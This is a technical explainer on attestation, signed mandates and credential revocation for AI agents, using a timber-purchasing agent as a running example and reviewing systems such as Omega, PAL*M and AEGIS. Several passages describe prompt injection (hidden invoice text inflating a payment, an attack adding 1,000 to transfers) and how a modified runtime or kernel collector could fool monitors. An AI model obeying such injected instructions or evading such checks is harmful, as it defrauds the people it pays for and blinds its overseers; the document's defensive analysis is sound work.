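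The paper is not entirely clear about how cloud keys work. It says that keys never leave the secure hardware that generated them, but also that a key service releases them to environments with the expected measurement. Perhaps the service keeps the key and only lets those environments use it. The difference matters because a flawed build could copy a key it had been given.

### The mandate and the request

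The signed permission is called a mandate. In the payment example, a manager at the furniture maker would sign a mandate that contains:

- a hash of the agent's public key
- the authenticator and its minimum assurance level, here AL3
- the payment service, as the only place where the agent may use the key
- the permitted action, which is paying the timber supplier up to 5,000 euros in total
- the actions that need fresh approval, for example any payment above 1,000 euros
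- whether the agent may delegate part of the job to another agent
- the expiry time, 6 p.m. on Friday

The manager signs with a passkey, using the hash of the mandate as the challenge, so existing passkeys work without changes. But a passkey prompt does not normally display the challenge, so the manager has to trust the software that shows the mandate. If that software had been modified, it could show a limit of 5,000 euros and request a signature for 50,000.

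For each payment, the authenticator checks the request against the mandate. It then signs a record containing the action, the service's challenge, the mandate's hash, the assurance level, a counter and the service's origin (its web address). If the payment needs fresh approval, the authenticator sends a summary to the manager's phone, and the manager's passkey signs a hash of that exact request.

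The runtime reads the origin from the live encrypted connection and supplies it to the authenticator, much as a browser does for a passkey. The model cannot set it. If the model follows a link in an invoice to a fake copy of the payment service, the runtime reports the fake site's address. The authenticator has no key for that address, so the login fails.

This protection depends on the runtime reporting the correct address. A modified runtime could connect to the fake site but report the real site's address. The fake site could then pass on a challenge from the real payment service and collect a valid signature. At AL3 the measurement should reveal the modified runtime, but AL2 has no such check.

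### What the payment service checks

Ganesan has the relying party make its checks in this order:

1. The credential exists and nobody has revoked it.
2. The service identifier and origin are its own.
3. The challenge is fresh and unused.
4. The signature is valid.
5. The counter has increased.
6. The mandate matches the registered one and has not expired.
7. The mandate permits the action.
8. The assurance level meets the requirements of both the mandate and the service.
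9. Any required human approval is present and covers this request.

If every check passes, the service issues a short-lived access token. The agent must prove that it has its private key whenever it uses the token, so someone who steals only the token can't use it.

The counter is meant to reveal copied keys. Suppose the last signature the service accepted had counter 40, and a thief has a copy of the key. The thief signs a payment with counter 41, which the service accepts. When the real agent also signs with 41, the service detects that the counter has not increased and revokes the credential. The thief's payment has already gone through by then, and if the real agent never signs again, the service will not detect the copy. The service can also revoke a credential that nobody has copied, if an honest agent sends two requests at once and number 42 arrives before number 41.

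An attacker might resend an old request in the hope that its low counter will get the agent's credential revoked. The service rejects the request at step 3, before it checks the counter, so the credential is not revoked.

A payment of 480 euros goes through without human approval. If the runtime changes the invoice to 4,800, the manager receives a request for that amount and may notice the mistake. However, a modified runtime could request 900 euros, which is below the approval limit, and the authenticator would sign because it cannot check whether the model proposed the payment. Ganesan also warns that people who receive too many approval requests may stop reading them.

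### What the design leaves out

Nobody has tested whether this works in practice. Ganesan has not built a full implementation and gives only an informal security analysis. He judges that the design would have blocked the Nx theft because no credentials would have been on disk to steal. That is reasonable for services that support the design. For older services, a broker would still have to obtain ordinary tokens, although it would keep them from the model.

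Malware could also ask the authenticator for signatures instead of stealing a key. On a laptop, the authenticator accepts requests only from processes it launched and their descendants. But coding agents often install packages, and a malicious installation script started by the agent would be such a descendant. It might therefore get signatures for anything the mandate allows without fresh approval.

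The design does not protect against attackers with administrator privileges on a developer's machine, because they can defeat the check that identifies the process requesting credentials. In the payment example, this rules out running the agent on the software company's laptops, since the payment service has to guard against the company's administrators.

### Renewal and revocation

Short-lived credentials limit how long a mistaken approval has effect. If the issuer learns that an approved build has a flaw, it can remove the build from its list, and every machine running that build will fail its next renewal. With one-hour credentials, the last one issued to that build expires within an hour of the removal.

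Renewing credentials is less useful for detecting changes to a running machine, because every new SEV-SNP report repeats the measurement taken at launch. The issuer can still catch a withdrawn build or outdated firmware at renewal.

Very short credential lifetimes make the agent depend on the issuer staying available. If the runtime renews a one-hour credential after 30 minutes, the agent can keep working through a 30-minute issuer outage. A five-minute credential renewed halfway through allows only two and a half minutes.

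In Carleton's draft, the platform retires an agent by no longer signing statements for it. The draft's example statement lasts five minutes. If the service's access tokens last an hour, a retired agent could exchange its final statement for a token just before the statement expires and keep its access for up to 65 minutes after retirement. Carleton notes that no signal yet exists to tell a service that an agent has been permanently retired.

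For faster revocation, AIMS uses the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, which lets systems notify each other of events such as a cancelled session. Recipients must stop using cached tokens that are no longer valid. Lombardo and others have proposed an extension for workloads, which would cover replaced credentials and withdrawn trust. In Ganesan's design, the authenticator also destroys the corresponding keys when a session is cancelled at the company's identity provider. The payment service should still mark the credential as revoked in its own records, because the software company could disconnect the authenticator before the signal arrives.

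The Nx attack shows why credentials should expire automatically even when they can be revoked. Many of the stolen secrets kept working after GitHub had deleted the repositories, and GitGuardian suspected that their owners did not know about the leak. A credential with an expiry time stops working even if its owner never learns that it was stolen.

### Software updates and moves between machines

When the software company fixes a bug in the runtime, the new build has a different measurement, so the issuer will reject it until a reviewer approves it and adds its reference value. The issuer can accept both builds during the update, but afterwards it must remove the old build's reference value. Otherwise, the company could reinstall the buggy version and continue to receive credentials.

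The new build may be unable to read the old identity key if the old runtime encrypted it with a key derived from its own measurement. The simplest solution is to create a new key pair and attest again. Under AIMS, the agent's identifier stays the same, so permissions attached to it carry over. Ganesan's mandate names the key instead, so a new key needs a new mandate.

This gives the manager more control over keys, but not over builds. The mandate specifies an assurance level but not a measurement, so whoever maintains the list of expected measurements decides which runtime may use the manager's permission.

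Moving a runtime to another machine causes a similar problem. On AMD hardware, the runtime may have encrypted its identity key with a key derived from the chip's VCEK, so a different chip cannot decrypt it. Copying the identity key unencrypted would expose it. The new machine should instead create its own key and attest, or get the old key from a key service that checks the machine first.

In Ganesan's design, when an agent moves from a laptop to the cloud, the cloud agent gets a new credential under a child mandate, and the old key stays on the laptop. The original mandate has to allow delegation. The child mandate cannot add services or actions, expire later than the original, or lower the minimum assurance level (AL). An agent whose mandate requires AL3 could not start on an ordinary laptop, which typically reaches AL2.

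If the original mandate and the child mandate each allow 5,000 euros, the two agents could together spend 10,000. The payment service has to count both agents' spending against the original limit, and it should revoke the laptop agent's credential if that agent has finished.

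## Deciding what to measure: code, policies, tools and model weights

A payment service that accepts only approved runtimes has to decide which parts of the agent the approval covers. The timber-purchasing agent includes a program that handles the identity key, rules about suppliers and amounts, a system prompt, several tools and a language model that may take up many gigabytes. The software company can replace any of these without changing the others.

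### How a register builds up a measurement

A TPM's registers start from a known value, usually zero. Software can only extend a register, which combines the old value with the hash of a new component:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

Each program hashes the next one and extends the register with that hash before starting it. A modified program can record false hashes for anything it loads later, but the program before it has already recorded the modified program's own hash, and no later extension can undo that.

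Suppose the runtime loads a key handler, a payment policy and a log recorder, whose hashes are 17, 42 and 5. Real registers hold 256 bits or more, but the one in this example holds only two digits to keep the arithmetic simple. Each extension replaces the register's value with the last two digits of 3 × old value + hash.

| What the runtime loads | After the first component | After the second | After the third |
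|---|---|---|---|
| Key handler, policy, recorder | 17 | 93 | 84 |
| The same, but with an altered policy whose hash is 43 | 17 | 94 | 87 |
| Key handler, recorder, policy | 17 | 56 | 10 |

The final value depends on every component and on their order. In the toy version, an attacker could load a recorder whose hash is 2 after the altered policy and return the value to 84. With SHA-256, nobody knows how to find such a combination.

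The machine also sends a list of each component's hash in loading order, because a wrong final value does not show which component changed. The verifier repeats the extensions, and if the result matches the register value that the TPM signed, the list is accurate even though ordinary software wrote it. The verifier can then compare each entry with its own reference value. The list also helps when programs start in parallel, because their order, and therefore the final value, can vary from one start to the next.

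In Omega, the agent platform built by Bodea and colleagues, the hardware measures the trusted monitor, and the monitor's software TPM continues the chain of measurements from there. The monitor loads the virtual machine's firmware, which loads the software that manages the agents. The monitor contains the expected hashes and stops the start-up if a measured hash doesn't match. A new version of the management software therefore needs a new monitor, which changes the hardware's measurement.

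### A small core or the whole agent

The smallest useful measurement covers the code that handles the identity key, the code that checks each action against the policy, and the recorder. If their measurements match the reference values, the payment service can verify that approved code compared the payment with the 5,000-euro limit before signing it. The limit still applies if the software company has replaced the model with a cheaper one.

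The payment service still cannot verify whether the timber cost 480 euros or 4,800. To rule out a runtime that alters invoices, the measurement must include the code that fetches documents and assembles the model's input. This code is larger than the core and changes whenever the agent gets a new document format or tool.

At the other extreme, the measurement could cover the whole agent, including its prompt, tools and weights. Approval would then take much more work. If the software company uses three runtime builds, four prompts and two models, one combined hash could take 24 values. Hashing each part separately requires only nine reference values, although the payment service may have to rule out combinations that nobody has tested.

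| What the measurement covers | What a match establishes | What it leaves unproved | Likely rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key handler, policy enforcement, recorder | Approved code checked the payment and wrote the log | Which model proposed the payment and what it had read | With releases and security fixes |
| Input assembly and local tools | Approved code passed documents to the model and carried out its tool calls | Whether the documents were true | Whenever a tool or document format changes |
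| System prompt and configuration | The runtime loaded the approved standing instructions | Whether the model followed them | Often, perhaps daily |
| Model weights | The runtime loaded the approved model | Whether the model's decisions were sensible | When the company replaces or fine-tunes the model |

Some things that change often do not need measuring. The furniture maker's manager has already signed the mandate, so the core can check that signature and read the supplier, limit and expiry time from the mandate. A reviewer could sign each approved prompt the same way. The measurement then only has to cover the core and the reviewer's public key. But an old prompt would still have a valid signature, so the core would also need to enforce a minimum version number.

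Tools that run on someone else's server are harder to measure. The runtime can hash the description that a tool server sends, which reveals a later change to the description but not to the program behind it. Even if the server attests its own software, the attestation covers only what the server measured. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component behaves as its measurement implies once Omega has validated it, and they do not defend against a later compromise.

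Omega gives some evidence of how much a small core can do. Its policy engine runs outside the agents and checks every message they send to a tool or to another agent. A rule can limit the servers, functions, argument values or number of calls. In tests with GPT OSS 120B, five kinds of attack used hidden instructions to make the model misuse its tools. Between 90% and 100% of attempts succeeded without the policy, and none did with it. Each check took about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model's response.

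However, the researchers wrote each policy for an attack they already knew about. One attack told the model to add 1,000 to any money transfer, so a request to send $125 became $1,125. The policy asked the user to confirm every transfer, and the result assumes that the user would refuse the altered one. The attacks also disrupted ordinary work even when the policy was active. The model made the correct tool call for 81% of tasks after reading a malicious instruction, compared with 99% under normal conditions.

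### Hashing the model weights

A model's weights are numbers stored in one or more large files. The runtime can hash these files as it reads them into protected memory. If it hashed them on disk and loaded them afterwards, the host could replace them in between.

The hash identifies an exact file. Many operators convert weights to lower precision to save memory, and the converted file has a different hash. An operator may also add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. If the measurement leaves out the adapter, the base model's hash will still match. The measurement should also include the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers that the model takes as input.

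*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) hashes the inputs and outputs of an operation and puts the hashes in the processor's signed report. For a single response, it hashes the prompt, the tokenizer, the weights and the response. For a chat, it also hashes the earlier conversation. A verifier can then check that a particular model produced a particular answer, which a measurement taken only at start-up does not show. The paper measures the overhead of this method on an Intel TDX machine with an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor.

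Hashing accounted for nearly all the added time. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights take up 15 GB, a single proof took about 27 seconds of hashing and less than one second to obtain the signed reports. At that speed, roughly half a gigabyte per second, hashing a 400 GB model would take about 13 minutes.

| Proof for Llama-3.1-8B | Time without PAL\*M | Time with PAL\*M | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
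| One prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| A simulated session of 50 prompts | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 12.8% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues give smaller figures, 66% and 11.4%, because they divide the added time by the total time with PAL\*M instead of the time without it. They state in the abstract that the overhead for common operations is below 11%, but this session's overhead is higher by either calculation.

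A 27-second delay would be inconvenient for a purchasing agent that needs a proof for every payment. The agent can avoid most of the delay by hashing the weights once, when it loads them, and keeping both the weights and the hash in protected memory, as Omega does.

The same system can also produce evidence about how a model was trained. Training data often does not fit in protected memory, so the software reads records from an ordinary disk in random order. Extending a register with each record would give a different result for every order. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record to a number and multiplies the numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. With toy hashes of 3, 5 and 7 and the prime 11, the product is 105 and the remainder is 6, whatever the order.

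PAL\*M attaches each record's position in the dataset to the record before hashing it. Otherwise the host could return record 8 when the software asked for record 5, and record 5 when it asked for record 8, without changing the product. Training GPT-2, a small model, on a collection of books took 425 minutes with this method and 401 without it.

### Combining the reports of two processors

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory and firmware. TDX and SEV-SNP protect the main processor's memory but not the GPU's. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential mode that protects this memory, and they can sign a report on their firmware and settings.

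The GPU's report does not identify the model, so software in the virtual machine hashes the weights before sending them to the GPU over an encrypted connection. To set up that connection, the virtual machine and the GPU authenticate each other with SPDM, a standard protocol for securing communication with hardware devices. The GPU then rejects requests that arrive outside the connection, including requests from the host.

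A verifier that received the two reports separately could not tell whether they described the same machine. The software company could send a processor report from the machine that ran the agent and a GPU report from another machine in the same building. The virtual machine therefore puts a hash of the GPU's report into the user-data field of the processor's report. The verifier makes four checks:

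1. The processor's report has a valid signature and the measurement of an approved virtual machine.
2. The hash in the user-data field matches the GPU report, together with the nonce and the agent's public key.
3. The GPU's report has a valid signature that leads back to NVIDIA.
4. The GPU's firmware has an approved version, and confidential mode is on.

The hash shows only that software in the virtual machine chose this GPU report. The verifier relies on the approved software to include the report of the GPU it is connected to, so the measurement must cover the code that sets up the connection.

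Both teams checked their protocols with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for attacks by someone who controls the network. Such a check assumes that the hardware works. Chantasantitam and colleagues also left out the case where the host reassigns the GPU. They treated the virtual machine and the GPU as one trusted unit, reasoning that the two must exchange keys before they can start in confidential mode.

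### Measuring in layers

Measuring everything again for each request is impractical for an operator that runs many agents. Omega, a system by Bodea and colleagues, therefore reuses its measurements of what stays the same between requests. It attests the platform once, when a user first connects, and stores the hashes of the model, adapters and agent code when it first loads them. For each later request, it hashes the user's input, the user's policy and the result, and adds the stored hashes to the report.

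| What Omega attests | Average time | When |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, including the GPU | 8.3 s | First connection |
| Model | 15.6 s | First use |
| Agent | 1.6 s | First use |
| Input and output | about 0.2 s | Every request |

Attestation therefore takes nearly 26 seconds for a first request and about a fifth of a second for later ones. The agents also share one confidential virtual machine. Omega starts an agent in roughly a tenth of a second, while a separate virtual machine for each agent would take about 18 seconds to start.

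The tested prototype lacked the design's privilege levels, which keep agents away from the software TPM, and the researchers evaluated it without the measured start-up. They estimated from the number of calls between levels that the missing isolation would add at most 0.03% to the running time. This estimate is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that the complete system protects its measurements from a hostile agent. The comparison of agents' response times also left out the time Omega spends hashing.

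### The cost of confidential mode

These attestation times add to the overhead of running the model in confidential mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured that overhead on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Each workload ran with and without protection on the same machine, disks and model files.

| Workload | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
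|---|---|
| One GPU, patched and fully optimised software | Under 1% |
| Large model on four GPUs, mostly generating text | About 1.5% |
| Large model on eight GPUs, mostly generating text | About 3% |
| One GPU, standard software without these optimisations | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The two single-GPU results differ so much because of how the main processor gives the GPU its work. Each instruction to start a calculation took 3.5 microseconds without confidential mode and 15.7 with it, because confidential mode encrypts the instruction. Generating one token for each request in a batch can take well over a hundred such instructions. In a test program with 181 instructions per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times slower. When the program recorded all the instructions in advance and submitted them together, the slowdown fell to 4%.

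When a model runs on several GPUs, most of the remaining overhead comes from encrypting the data they send each other. Better software cannot remove all of it, but an operator can reduce it by using no more GPUs than the model needs.

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and the independent result they cite comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chips. They tested one physical server and didn't measure attestation or the time a protected virtual machine takes to start. Even the unoptimised slowdown would hardly matter for a purchasing agent that handles a few invoices an hour, but it would matter much more to a company that serves thousands of agents from the same GPUs.

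### Proposed claims for attestation tokens

Each hardware maker has its own report format, and none of them has a field for a model or a prompt. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) is an IETF standard format for attestation claims, but it has no AI-specific claims either. Messous, Morand and Liu (2026), in *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose a set. It includes:

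- an identifier and a hash for the model, and a separate hash for its architecture
- a hash of the policy on what input the agent may receive
- an identifier for the training data, and the privacy setting used in training
- the data-retention policy, such as "none" or "24h"
- the agent's owner, capabilities and permitted network addresses
- a reference to a list of the software that the agent depends on

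An attesting component can compute the hashes itself, but it cannot measure whether the agent deletes data after 24 hours or what privacy setting somebody used in training months earlier. The signature on such a claim shows who made it, and a relying party should give the claim no more weight than the signer's word. The proposal also has no specific claim for the system prompt or the code of the agent's tools, though it mentions prompts and tools as possible future additions.

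The tokens can be nested. The platform's token contains one for the protected environment, which contains one for the agent, which contains one for each model. Different owners can sign the inner tokens with their own keys, and a lead verifier passes each part to a specialised verifier. If one part fails, the lead verifier must reject the whole token unless its policy allows an exception. Messous and colleagues want the trusted layer above the agent to supply the model's hash, which avoids relying on the agent's own report.

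Many agents call a model on the provider's servers, so their runtime never has the weights. In that case, the draft recommends including the model's identifier, which the verifier can compare with a statement from the provider. The payment service then has to trust that statement unless the provider also attests the server that runs the model.

*The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) describes a protocol that aims to keep the measurements private. The agent uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, the agent could prove that the hash of its configuration matches a value recorded at enrolment. A prototype took about 187 milliseconds to create a proof and less than 5 milliseconds to check one. But something trustworthy still has to compute the hash from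 the software the agent is running. Damodaran acknowledges that the protocol does not detect model weights replaced after enrolment.

Both proposals are individual drafts, not standards, and no working group had adopted either when it was posted. The second version of the token proposal dates from February 2026, with a stated expiry date of 27 August. The first version of Damodaran's draft dates from April and was due to expire on 7 October. A payment service that wants to use such claims today has to agree with the software company on what they mean.

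### Where reference values come from

If the software company supplies the reference values itself, the payment service has only the company's word that they belong to an honest runtime.

With a reproducible build, the payment service does not need to trust the company's claim about which source code produced the program. A reviewer with access to the source code can compile it and check that the result has the same hash. This works only if the same source always produces an identical file. Compilers often insert the current time or process files in an unpredictable order, so the developers must remove these differences and specify the exact versions of all their build tools. The reviewer still has to read the source code, since a reproducible build only shows that the program came from it.

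The software company could also give one customer a special build. To guard against this, the company publishes the hash of every build in a public log that it can add to but not secretly change, and the verifier accepts only builds whose hashes appear there. The company can still publish a harmful build, but it cannot hide it from anyone who reads the log.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests from Apple devices on Apple's servers, uses such a log. Under the design Apple published in 2024, a device encrypts its request so that only servers whose software measurement is in the log can read it. Apple committed to releasing the software image of each production build within 90 days of its log entry. Researchers can examine an image and run it in a virtual environment on a Mac with demonstration models. Apple has published the source code of only some components, so outsiders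 cannot rebuild an image from source and must study the compiled code.

This gives researchers much more to examine than most cloud services do, but a device may trust a new build for weeks before anyone outside Apple has seen it. Apple also makes the chips, writes the software, runs the servers and maintains the log. In the payment example, at least three organisations share those jobs, so a single dishonest company would have less control. The furniture maker's payment service could also be stricter than Apple by refusing a build until a reviewer has approved it.

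Nobody can check a large model by rebuilding it, because training costs too much and rarely produces exactly the same weights twice. The reference value for an open model can be the hash of the file that the developer published, but the developer of a private model has to supply the hash. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a partial substitute for rebuilding, which uses signed evidence to link each stage to the next. One proof shows that fine-tuning on a given dataset produced a given set of weights, though someone still has to judge whether the dataset was suitable. Another shows that those weights produced an answer.

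### What a matching measurement misses

Approved code can contain mistakes. Suppose a policy should allow only one payment per invoice, but its author misspelled the name of the payment tool in the rule that counts calls. The count stays at zero, and the agent can pay the same invoice five times. Every machine with this policy produces the expected hash, so the verifier accepts it. Measurement does make the problem easier to fix, because the verifier can later identify and reject machines that still use the faulty policy.

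The model's input can also mislead an agent whose software is correct. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The timber supplier's invoice might contain white text on a white background that instructs the agent to pay 4,800 euros instead of 480. The runtime passes on the invoice unchanged. The code, system prompt and weights have not changed either, so the measurement stays the same however often the verifier repeats the attestation.

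Damodaran warns that a valid attestation is a false signal when the agent's behaviour has drifted in this way. He treats consistent behaviour as a separate requirement, which his protocol does not meet. With a hash of the conversation, as in PAL\*M, an investigator who had a copy of the invoice could later show that it contained the hidden text, but the hash would not stop the payment.

### Attesting behaviour with AEGIS

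Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, propose attesting what an agent does instead of its components. Their system, AEGIS, runs on computing clusters that many researchers share. Each agent gets a signed profile that lists the files it may read, the servers it may contact, the tools it may run, and how much data it may send.

Small monitoring programs in the operating system's kernel record when the agent opens or reads a file, connects to a server, sends data or starts a program. Every second, a collector on the same machine signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier. If the agent has broken its profile, the verifier can slow it down, remove its access to files, suspend it or end its session. The verifier also compares agents. If one agent writes to a file and another soon reads it, they may be passing data.

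AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that the researchers built, in three trials of each. Detection took about half a second because they started each attack halfway through a one-second interval. The verifier used less than 0.06% of the processor's time, but monitoring caused a 28% slowdown in a test program that only read files. AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows with 42 actions in total, but this sample is small enough to be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 7% per action.

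In a controlled test by Li and colleagues, the rules about permitted behaviour and the other checks caught three of the four attacks. Catching the fourth required an optional search for known attack patterns, which is switched off by default, even though Li and colleagues criticise such searches and present the rules as the main defence. A profile that only listed permitted file paths caught none of the four.

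AEGIS would help against some prompt injections targeting the purchasing agent. If a hidden instruction led the agent to read the furniture maker's payroll files or contact an unknown server, the agent would violate its profile. But paying the inflated invoice would not violate the profile, because the agent would open the same invoice file, connect to the same payment service and send about the same amount of data whether it paid 480 euros or 4,800. The payment amount is inside an encrypted message that AEGIS does not read.

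Another weakness is that AEGIS reacts only after the agent has done something wrong. In the tests, the attacked agents sent between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected them. Losing that much of a large scientific dataset may be harmless, but many private keys are only 32 bytes long. A payment could also finish within the second. Omega's policy engine avoids this delay by checking each tool call before it leaves the machine.

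The payment service also has reason for doubt because AEGIS relies on the kernel, the collector and the cluster's administrators being trustworthy. This suits a research centre that wants to protect itself from hijacked agents. In the payment example, though, the software company controls the kernel and could change the collector to report good behaviour, which would make the signed summaries another self-report. The company could put the kernel and the collector inside a protected virtual machine, where the hardware would measure them, but Li and colleagues did not build or test this version.

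Catching the inflated invoice requires a record of the correct amount. If the furniture maker signs a purchase order for 480 euros, the measured core can compare every payment with the order and refuse to sign one for 4,800, regardless of what the model has read. This works for planned purchases, but when the agent negotiates a price itself, there is no signed amount to compare against, so the core can only apply the general limit or refer the payment to the manager.

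## Checking an attestation step by step

Once the payment service has reference values for the builds it accepts, it can check evidence from the machine that runs the purchasing agent. The steps below are for an AMD SEV-SNP report, but evidence from other manufacturers' hardware needs the same kinds of checks.

### The six steps

| Step | What the checker does | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
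| 1. Nonce | Sends a fresh random number and later confirms that the report covers it | The operator replays a report from before it modified the runtime |
| 2. Certificates | Follows the certificates from the attestation key to the manufacturer's root key and looks them up in the current revocation list | A script signs reports with a key it has just created, or a thief keeps using an attestation key that the manufacturer has revoked |
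| 3. Report | Verifies the signature, the minimum firmware version and that debugging is off | Someone edits the runtime's hash, exploits a hole in old firmware or reads the protected memory |
| 4. Measurements | Compares the hashes in the report with the reference values | A genuine processor accurately reports a runtime that alters invoices, and nobody notices |
| 5. Identity key | Recomputes the hash of the nonce and the agent's public key and compares it with the report's user data | A machine with a modified runtime presents the report of an honest one |
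| 6. Local policy | Applies the payment service's own rules to the result and to the payment | An approved runtime pays the same invoice twice |

The nonce has to come first because the machine must include it in the report. The later steps read other fields of the report, which the checker can't trust until it has verified the certificates and the signature. The checker should reject the report at the first failure instead of adding up a score, since a perfect measurement cannot make up for a bad signature.

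A nonce works only if the checker creates it, remembers which session it belongs to and accepts it only once. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes Private Processing, which Meta built to run AI features on WhatsApp messages inside TEEs. Before the audit, the server's report contained neither a timestamp nor a nonce from the client, so an attacker who broke into a TEE once could have saved its report and connection keys and used them to impersonate the server indefinitely.

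Nonces require a message in each direction. Where that is impractical, RFC 9334 allows timestamps from synchronised clocks, or epoch identifiers, values that a trusted source sends to everyone at intervals. With either method, an old report still passes until the permitted time runs out or the next epoch begins.

The audit also dealt with firmware versions. Meta made the client compare the version in the report with the one in the VCEK certificate, then enforce minimum versions written into WhatsApp's source code. This keeps the server from lowering the minimum, but users who postpone an app update keep the old minimum. CyberInsider (2026) reports that the audit found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, and that Meta addressed them all before releasing the feature.

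The debug flag is easy to forget because developers need debugging while they test. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains that debug mode lets the host's software decrypt a virtual machine's memory. On SEV-SNP the flag is separate from the measurement, so a machine with debugging on can report the approved hash while its host copies the identity key out of memory.

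Even if the attestation is flawless, the payment service still has to judge the payment itself. Sokolov (2026), in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, works through a very similar payment. The service checks the permission and confirms that the agent's account of the action and outcome matches what the service itself saw, that nobody has used the action's identifier before, and that the attestation result still applies.

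### Checking the evidence directly or through a verifier service

To do all six steps itself, the payment service would have to keep the manufacturers' root certificates, download revocation lists, set minimum firmware versions and obtain reference values. It would also need software to read each manufacturer's report format. This is manageable for one agent on one type of processor, but much harder for a service that accepts agents from hundreds of operators. A verifier service does the first five steps for many customers and returns a signed result in a single format.

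The payment service then has to trust the verifier's signing key as much as it trusts the processor's. Anyone who steals the verifier's key can approve any machine without attacking any hardware. The payment service also has to trust that the verifier makes every check and uses suitable reference values, because a signed verdict of "approved" looks the same even if the verifier skipped a check. If the verifier is down, payments stop unless the payment service has a recent result it is willing to reuse.

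A verifier also gets information about its customers. Mihalcea points out that in the background-check model, this includes which machine is being appraised, when, and for which relying party. An outside verifier could use this to work out how often the furniture maker's agent makes payments.

Intel runs a verifier service called Intel Trust Authority. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026) announces that SecretVM, a platform for protected virtual machines, has added the service. Each machine can return a token with a verdict signed by Intel rather than the cloud company. Anyone who relies on Intel TDX already depends on Intel's keys, so using the service doesn't require trusting another company, but it does add another place where Intel could make a mistake.

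By default, Intel appraises the machine under a policy that comes with the SecretVM platform. Intel's signature shows that the machine met this policy, but the payment service would still have to find out what the policy requires. Operators can add their own policies, and the machine then returns one token for each policy.

### The four result tiers

Verifiers need a common way to express a verdict. The IETF working group on remote attestation has a draft for this, *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (AR4SI), which was still unfinished in mid-2026. An AR4SI result can contain separate values for several aspects of the machine, such as its hardware, configuration and executables. Each value is a small whole number that falls into one of four tiers.

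| Tier | What the verifier asserts | A sensible response from the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming | This aspect meets the verifier's policy | Go on to its own rules |
| Warning | This aspect has a possible problem | Refuse, or ask the manager, depending on the amount |
| Contraindicated | This aspect is untrustworthy | Refuse |
| None | Nothing, because the evidence did not support a conclusion | Treat the aspect as unchecked |

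AR4SI advises relying parties to treat a value of 0, which is in the "none" tier, exactly as if the value were missing, so it shouldn't count as a pass. If the payment service needs to know that the hardware is genuine, its policy has to require an affirming value for hardware, because the absence of a bad value doesn't prove that the hardware is genuine.

Each tier describes what the verifier concluded from the evidence, and none of them means "too old". If the verifier affirmed on Monday that the machine was running the approved build, that statement about Monday is still true on Thursday, but the payment service has to decide whether Monday's state is good enough for Thursday's payment. Sokolov therefore treats "expired" as a separate condition, which a relying party detects from a nonce mismatch or an expiry time in the token. Expired evidence calls for a new check rather than the investigation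 that a contraindicated result would require.

The verifier must check that the evidence is recent enough to appraise, and the payment service must check that the verifier's result is recent enough to act on. If the verifier accepts evidence up to one minute old and the payment service accepts results up to five minutes old, a payment could rely on evidence six minutes old. Each payment also needs protection against reused results, because even a two-minute-old result may already have been used for the same order.

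### Sokolov's experiment on an emulated TPM

Sokolov tested whether a checker could tell these conditions apart. He used a program that imitates a TPM, running on one workstation. In the simulated start-up, software extended four registers with hashes. One register stood for the language model, but it contained a labelled value instead of the hash of a real model file.

He then created a synthetic record of an agent's action. The emulated TPM produced a quote, which is a signed statement of the register values. A quote can also include data from outside the TPM, called qualifying data. Sokolov used a combination of the verifier's nonce and the hash of the action's outcome. A small program standing in for the verifier checked the signature, compared the qualifying data with the nonce and outcome it expected, and compared the registers with their recorded good values.

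| What the checker received | Register values | Qualifying data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh quote from the good state | Match | Match | Attested |
| A fresh quote after a change to the model's measurement | Differ | Match | Contested |
| The first quote again, in answer to a new nonce | Match | Nonce differs | Expired |
| The first quote with a forged outcome | Match | Outcome differs | Rejected |

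The changed model measurement matters most for the purchasing agent. The action record in the log still showed a properly authorised action, and the TPM's signature was valid, so an auditor could detect the change only by comparing the register values with the good ones.

The replayed quote and the forged outcome both failed the comparison of qualifying data. If a system hashes the nonce and the outcome together, the checker can't tell from a mismatch alone which of them is wrong. It could find out by recomputing the hash with earlier nonces. If one of them produces a match, the quote is a replay.

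A match shows that a particular outcome went into a quote from a particular state, but not that the model would give the same answer again. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so an investigator who gives the same model the same invoice may get a different response. To reproduce the answer, the investigator would need the sampling settings, the state of the random-number generator and the same numerical software. Even the order in which a GPU adds numbers can change the result slightly.

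### The run against Veraison

For a later test, Sokolov replaced his stand-in with a local instance of Veraison, an open-source verifier. The TPM was still emulated. This time the hash of the outcome went into a register, and the qualifying data held only the nonce.

| Evidence | Value for executables | Values for other aspects | Overall status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quote from the good state | 2 (affirming) | 0 (none) | Affirming |
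| A quote after a different outcome went into the register | 33 (warning) | 0 (none) | Contraindicated |
| A quote with one byte changed | 99 (contraindicated) | 99 (contraindicated) | Contraindicated |

In the middle row, the overall status was worse than any of the separate values. A payment service that checked only the value for executables and allowed warnings for small payments would have accepted evidence that Veraison had rejected. The service should check the overall status first and then also require particular values.

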